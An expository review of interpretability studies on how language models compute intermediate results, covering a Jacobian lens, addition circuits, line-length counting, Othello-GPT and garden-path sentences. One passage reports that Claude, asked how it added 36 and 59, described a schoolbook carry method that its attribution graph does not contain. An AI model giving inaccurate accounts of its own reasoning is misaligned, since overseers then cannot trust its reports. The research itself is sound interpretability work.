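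Some examples in *Verbalizable Representations* are harder to explain by adding related words. In one, Claude had chosen A and learned that the outcome made it either happy or sad. It had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words for repeating in the happy version and for switching in the sad one. Exchanging these signals reversed the choice. Neither "repeat" nor "switch" is closely tied to a particular letter, so the model has to combine the strategy with its previous choice.

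The longest chain in the paper comes from the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 answered with 49. On a scale where the model's last layer is 100, the lens ranked 21 (4 + 17) first at about layer 71, 42 (21 × 2) about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same layers mattered for the answer. This is evidence for at least three steps in sequence, although the review's attempt to reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen also failed.

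### How much of the signal the lens captures

The lens may find only part of how a model represents an intermediate result. To measure this, the researchers built a probe for each result by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split the probe into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, yet it had most of the effect on 90 two-hop questions:

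| What the researchers swapped | New answer became first choice |
|---|---|
| The words' lens directions | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the lens part in later layers. More generally, the largest part of a representation isn't necessarily the part that matters for a particular computation. This is relevant to the dispute about shallow features because a dictionary that reconstructs most of the variance could still miss the signal that later layers use to look up the answer.

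A word's appearance in the lens doesn't prove that the model uses it for the task at hand. In each of eight passages, the researchers replaced the signal for the passage's language with the signal for another language, such as Spanish with French. When Claude was asked about the language or an author who wrote in it, its answer matched the replacement. But when Claude continued a Spanish passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases. Writing in a language seems to rely on other signals, possibly with their own long circuits.

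### What models can do without these signals

To see which tasks need such signals, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the test would affect its internal computation more than its word choice. In the most severe version of the test, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

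Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores hardly changed on many other tasks, including judging the sentiment of a text, finding an answer in a passage, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. But its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On GSM8K's math problems, removing the directions did much less damage when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

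This fits the finding that researchers can remove half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU. A model can apparently score well on some benchmarks with little use of the intermediate results that the lens detects. But a task that the model can still do without those layers isn't necessarily shallow, because it may rely on intermediate results that have no single-word name or that lie outside the range of the lens.

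### Criticism of the lens and the workspace

The lens can only identify things that correspond to one token. It shows "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) as two separate words. It also can't show how words relate to each other, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication that the number belongs to the animal. The lens's output is unreadable in roughly the first third of the model, and its designers don't know whether those layers lack such signals or the method fails to find them.

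Two later papers examine what the method tends to pick up. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that it favours coherent features, which are directions along which a small change has a strong and consistent effect over the following layers and tokens. A signal that only one later layer uses, for one purpose, would be harder to find. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the readings as an average of what the model is likely to say, mostly in the near future. A word could therefore appear in the lens because it is likely to come up soon, not because the answer depends on it. A reading alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but the swaps help to do so.

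The most public criticism concerns the name "global workspace". The name comes from a theory of human consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many of its processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this information to a plan that a person can describe, and contrasts it with the unconscious control of posture. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes remarks by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. The critic Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the method can't be falsified as a way to track consciousness.

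*Verbalizable Representations* takes no position on whether models have experiences, and the evidence for intermediate results doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also says that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure. This makes the new method less original, but it also makes the intermediate results less likely to be an artefact of that method. Hoel's other point is that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace after looking at the data, which they acknowledge. The exact range of layers therefore deserves less confidence than the swaps.

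As the review points out, the lens finds variables but not the circuits that compute them, which is a more serious limit for the question of depth. The swaps show that the model uses "spider" before it produces "8", which sets a minimum number of steps after the word appears, but they don't show how many steps led from "spins webs" to "spider". The researchers haven't identified what causes a word to enter the workspace, so either a single lookup or a long computation could put it there.

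## Arithmetic, counting, syntax and board games

For a few simple tasks, researchers have studied both whether a model uses a signal and how it computes that signal. In each task, the model seems to have one high-level variable, such as a sum, the length of a line or the position of the discs on a board. A single general algorithm could compute this variable, or many narrow rules could each contribute a little. Rules that work in parallel need few sequential steps, however many rules there are, but they may fail on inputs that none of them covers.

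### Addition by many rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". The main model was Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. It treats numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, so it has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

Activation patching showed that the first MLP processes the numbers and the operator at their own tokens, and a few attention heads copy the results to the "=" sign. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later MLPs were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

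Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

Together, such rules can pick out an answer that none of them computes exactly. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one group of neurons promotes numbers from 150 to 180, a second promotes numbers from 140 to 165, and a third promotes numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three.

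The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that matched the rule, and generally fell less on other problems. This is good evidence for separate rules, because damage to a single algorithm would probably affect all problems about equally.

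The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Problems the model got wrong matched more rules on average than those it got right, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. In Pythia 6.9B, the rules developed gradually during training, and they already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method. However, they defined the types of rule by looking at neurons' activity, so they could have missed a pattern that people don't easily recognise.

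### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different description of much the same models. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that these models represent a number *a* approximately as a combination of

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

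The first term is a straight line that gives the number's size. The other terms place the number on four circles. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with *T* = 10, for example. The researchers call the whole shape a helix.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, as when you turn the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, two of the circles give:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Result |
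|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| *T* = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The larger circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the smaller circle, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with a helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. These results are strong evidence that the circles matter for addition.

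In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Counting the first layer's processing of each number, there are at least four steps in sequence. There could be more, because the helix for the sum becomes clearer over several layers.

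The middle of this account is missing. To rotate one number by the other, the model could use the identity

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos(*a*) cos(*b*) − sin(*a*) sin(*b*)

but the researchers could not find this calculation in the model. They show what goes into the MLPs and what comes out, and many narrow rules could produce the same output. They also acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and the number helix left out some of what GPT-J uses for multiplication and whole-number division.

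The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with *T* = 2, and one that promotes answers ending in 8 could be reading the circle with *T* = 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found patterns that repeat with the same four periods in the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons. The heuristics may therefore be how MLPs read and write the helices. But a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs information about the result, and neither study fully explains how the model combines the two numbers to get it.

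### Two paths to 95

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 with an attribution graph. The model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit at the same time:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Number to add | About 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Pair of numbers | About 36 and about 60 | Ends in 6 and ends in 9 |
| Sum | About 92 | Ends in 5 |

The rough estimate, 92, and the last digit, 5, are together enough to give the answer, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart and 95 is the closest of them to 92. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum.

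The last-digit path begins with one more latent, which activates on the token of a number ending in 9. The longest chain therefore has four latents in a row, followed by a step that combines the two paths into "95". The rough path runs in parallel, so it doesn't add to this count. Like any count from such a graph, this one may leave out steps that determine where the model attends.

The method differs from the one children learn at school. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the graph contains no such step. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Yan showed that probes can detect information about the carry, but not that models use it. The probe might instead compute the carry from the last digits of the two numbers.

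The latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is an entry in a small table, but Lindsey and colleagues found it active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a list of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict the minute when a period would end. The period began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45.

The same latent helped predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Before it can use the lookup table, the model has to determine that addition is appropriate and which numbers to add, so a single lookup can be part of a longer computation.

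A model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, the latents for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also activate latents that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other latents, which respond to the type of expression, help the model answer 27 instead of 9.

### Counting the characters in a line

When a text has lines of limited width, a model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to work out the length of each token and the width of the lines, because the input states neither.

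In the main example, a line can hold 50 characters, and the current one has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. The model therefore starts a new line, which it would not need to do for a shorter word such as "tin".

The character count begins in the first layer. Several attention heads each attend to a line break for a certain number of tokens after it, then spread their attention over recent tokens instead. From this pattern, each head makes a rough estimate of the count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, with a correction if the tokens are unusually long or short. The heads switch at different distances from the break, so their summed outputs cover the whole line.

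Five heads in the first layer predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raised this to 0.97. The model therefore represents the count clearly after only two layers, although no single head computes it accurately.

Although a linear probe on the residual stream after these layers reached an *R*² of 0.985, the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a winding curve, not a straight line with longer vectors for higher counts. The curve lies almost entirely in six dimensions. Sparse latents divide it into overlapping sections, such as one for about 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65.

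The curve lets the model distinguish many counts without using very long vectors for the high ones. It also makes it easier to compare the count with the width of the line. For a simplified version, place a count *i* and a width *k* on a circle at angles θ*i* and θ*k*, where θ is the angle per character. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle θ*e* and take the dot product, which gives

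match = cos(θ(*k* − *i* − *e*))

The match is strongest when *e* characters remain. If the count and the width were on straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to *k* × *i*, so it would keep growing with the count and not peak near the end of the line of text.

Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that perform such rotations, each with a different *e*. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads together distinguish the two. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A linear boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't.

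The circuit has at least three steps in sequence: counting, comparing the count with the width, and checking the next word. Refining the count in the second layer adds a fourth. The model also has to predict the next word, which may take longer.

Replacing the count's vector with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the six dimensions of the curve made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

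The researchers also disrupted the count by inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line. In lists of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place from which the model may need to start counting. The heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols from code.

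This failure shows that the count depends on learned cues about where to begin. The counting itself may still be reliable, because even an exact counter gives the wrong total if it starts in the wrong place.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move.

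In 2023, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The lists came from random legal games and didn't include the board or the rules. More than 99% of the model's predicted moves were legal.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts what researchers found inside OthelloGPT. Li's team first trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes made of small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached more than 99% accuracy from layer 4 onwards, counting from zero. Changing the model's activity along the directions these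 probes found also changed its moves.

A computation of at most five layers can therefore recover the board after dozens of moves. This is an example of the shortcuts that theorists have found for tracking a state. Singh and colleagues cite another study that found linear representations of the board even in a model with one layer and one attention head, although these were stronger in deeper models.

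In 2024, Lin and colleagues found many local rules in how Othello-GPT computes the board. For example, one neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect particular patterns that make a move legal.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation more systematically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees barely affected the model's accuracy, while removing them greatly reduced it.

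They also removed only the neurons for one pattern that makes a certain square legal. For squares away from the centre, this reduced the square's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The difference is clear evidence that the neurons have specific roles. But in most positions the model still gave the square a substantial probability, so other neurons must contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that track colour changes across moves and don't fit their description of local rules.

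In Othello, a bag of rules can be a complete algorithm for finding legal moves. A move is legal if the empty square is followed, in some straight line, by one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns, counting every direction and length from every starting square except the four central ones, which are never empty. Given the board, a single wide layer could check them all and find every legal move without error.

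The board representation is also real even if the model uses rules to update it, because later layers use the representation to choose moves, and changing it changes the moves. The finding by Lin and colleagues therefore corrects a claim about how the model computes the board, but doesn't undermine the earlier evidence that the model represents the board.

Researchers have more recently tested whether such a representation holds up on unfamiliar games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a test by Vafa and colleagues, who compared models trained on random games with models trained on championship games. A model trained on championship games could predict different moves for the same board, depending on the order of the moves that led to it. It also produced mostly invalid games after the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal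 ones. Models trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have an almost perfectly readable board, while still relying on patterns memorised from its training games.

Cao and colleagues measured how much probability the model trained on random games gives to illegal moves. The total stayed low but rose to 7.1% by move 58. The rise could mean that the rules work less well on crowded boards. Fewer squares are also legal late in the game, so the same uncertainty about each square would put more of the total probability on illegal ones.

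### Garden-path sentences

Grammar is a harder case because nobody has a complete list of rules. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) examines whether models use syntactic features or shallow heuristics to read garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong structure. For example, most readers of "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" to be what the politician signed, so they expect a comma next. If the next word is "was" instead, "the bill" is the subject of a new clause.

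Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find latents that affect this choice in Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. The circuit had 65 latents for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for a second type, such as "The guitarist knew the song". Most were word detectors in the embeddings or the first two layers. One was active only on "the" and affected which reading the model preferred, even though the word is compatible with both.

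Later layers had latents for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. The researchers tested these by strengthening the subject latents and switching off the object latents at "the bill", and adjusting the latents for the end of the clause. The model's prediction changed from a comma to "was". Changing the same number of random latents had no effect.

This suggests that the model uses both syntactic features and shallow cues. The syntactic latents take few steps to compute, since they are in layers 3 to 5 of a very small model, but they represent more than individual words. Most sentences also activated latents for both readings, so the model doesn't settle on one structure before the next word resolves the ambiguity.

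The circuits are far from complete. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of the model's preference each circuit reproduced by itself, where 1 means as much as the full model. The circuit for sentences like the one about the guitarist scored 0.20. The circuit for sentences like the one about the politician scored 3.48, probably because it left out latents that counteract the preference. The interventions show that syntactic latents can reverse the model's choice, but these scores make it hard to say how much the model normally depends on them.

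The researchers also asked Gemma 2 2B questions about complete garden-path sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. The model answered 71% to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of sentence, but it hardly used the syntactic latents that had helped it predict the next word. Many of the most important latents simply promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that respond to expressions such as "Of course". A feature can therefore be important for one task and almost irrelevant to another that seems to need the same information.

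The choice of dictionary may also affect these results. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with a method that splits information into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. On 50 garden-path sentences, the ordinary latents changed sharply depending on whether the sentence was misleading, while the predictable part hardly changed. The paper suggests that the predictable part contains information that models use to work out sentence structure. If so, a circuit made of ordinary latents could overstate the role of individual words.

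### Telling one algorithm from many rules

A model may use both abstract reasoning and memorised heuristics. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes the debate between these two explanations as unsettled. It considers a mixture likely, citing work by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), among others.

The structure of transformers makes it plausible that they add using a mixture of mechanisms. The residual stream is a sum, so a memorised answer, a rule for certain numbers and a general method can all add to the score of the same token. Training puts little pressure on the model to remove the weaker mechanisms as long as they help. If this is right, there may be no single answer to whether a model "really" adds, and it is more useful to ask which mechanism determines the answer on a given input.

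Inputs on which the mechanisms should give different answers are a better test than familiar inputs, on which every mechanism gives the right answer. In Othello, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move, and a model that relies on the board should then predict the same moves. For character counts, the test could be a line of unusually short tokens. Twenty one-character tokens take up only 20 characters, compared with about 80 for twenty tokens of average length. An exact counter would still get the count right, while the rough estimates in Claude's first layer would depend heavily on their correction for token length.

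*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the leading models it examined did poorly at addition as the numbers got longer. Most errors came from misaligning the numbers or from a wrong carry when the digits added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds made up 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The decline with length doesn't by itself rule out a general algorithm. If a model makes a mistake on each borderline carry with probability *p*, its chance of getting *n* of them right is

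(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, the formula gives 82% for 10 such carries and 36% for 50, even if the model applies the same method every time. The errors largely fitted this formula, but their location is better evidence about the mechanism. They clustered where the digits add up to 9 or 10, which is where a rough estimate of whether the digits reach 10 would fail. Random slips in copying or writing digits would not produce that pattern.

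A model that has learned a general method can still fail on new inputs. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so a rotation that works up to 99 might not work beyond it. Success on new inputs doesn't prove that a model has a general method either, as Othello's 960 patterns show. Researchers can learn more by combining unfamiliar inputs with ablation. If they remove the neurons for even numbers and the model fails only on new problems with even numbers, it probably depends on separate rules. If removing a small set of neurons hurts performance equally on all new problems, a shared algorithm is more likely.
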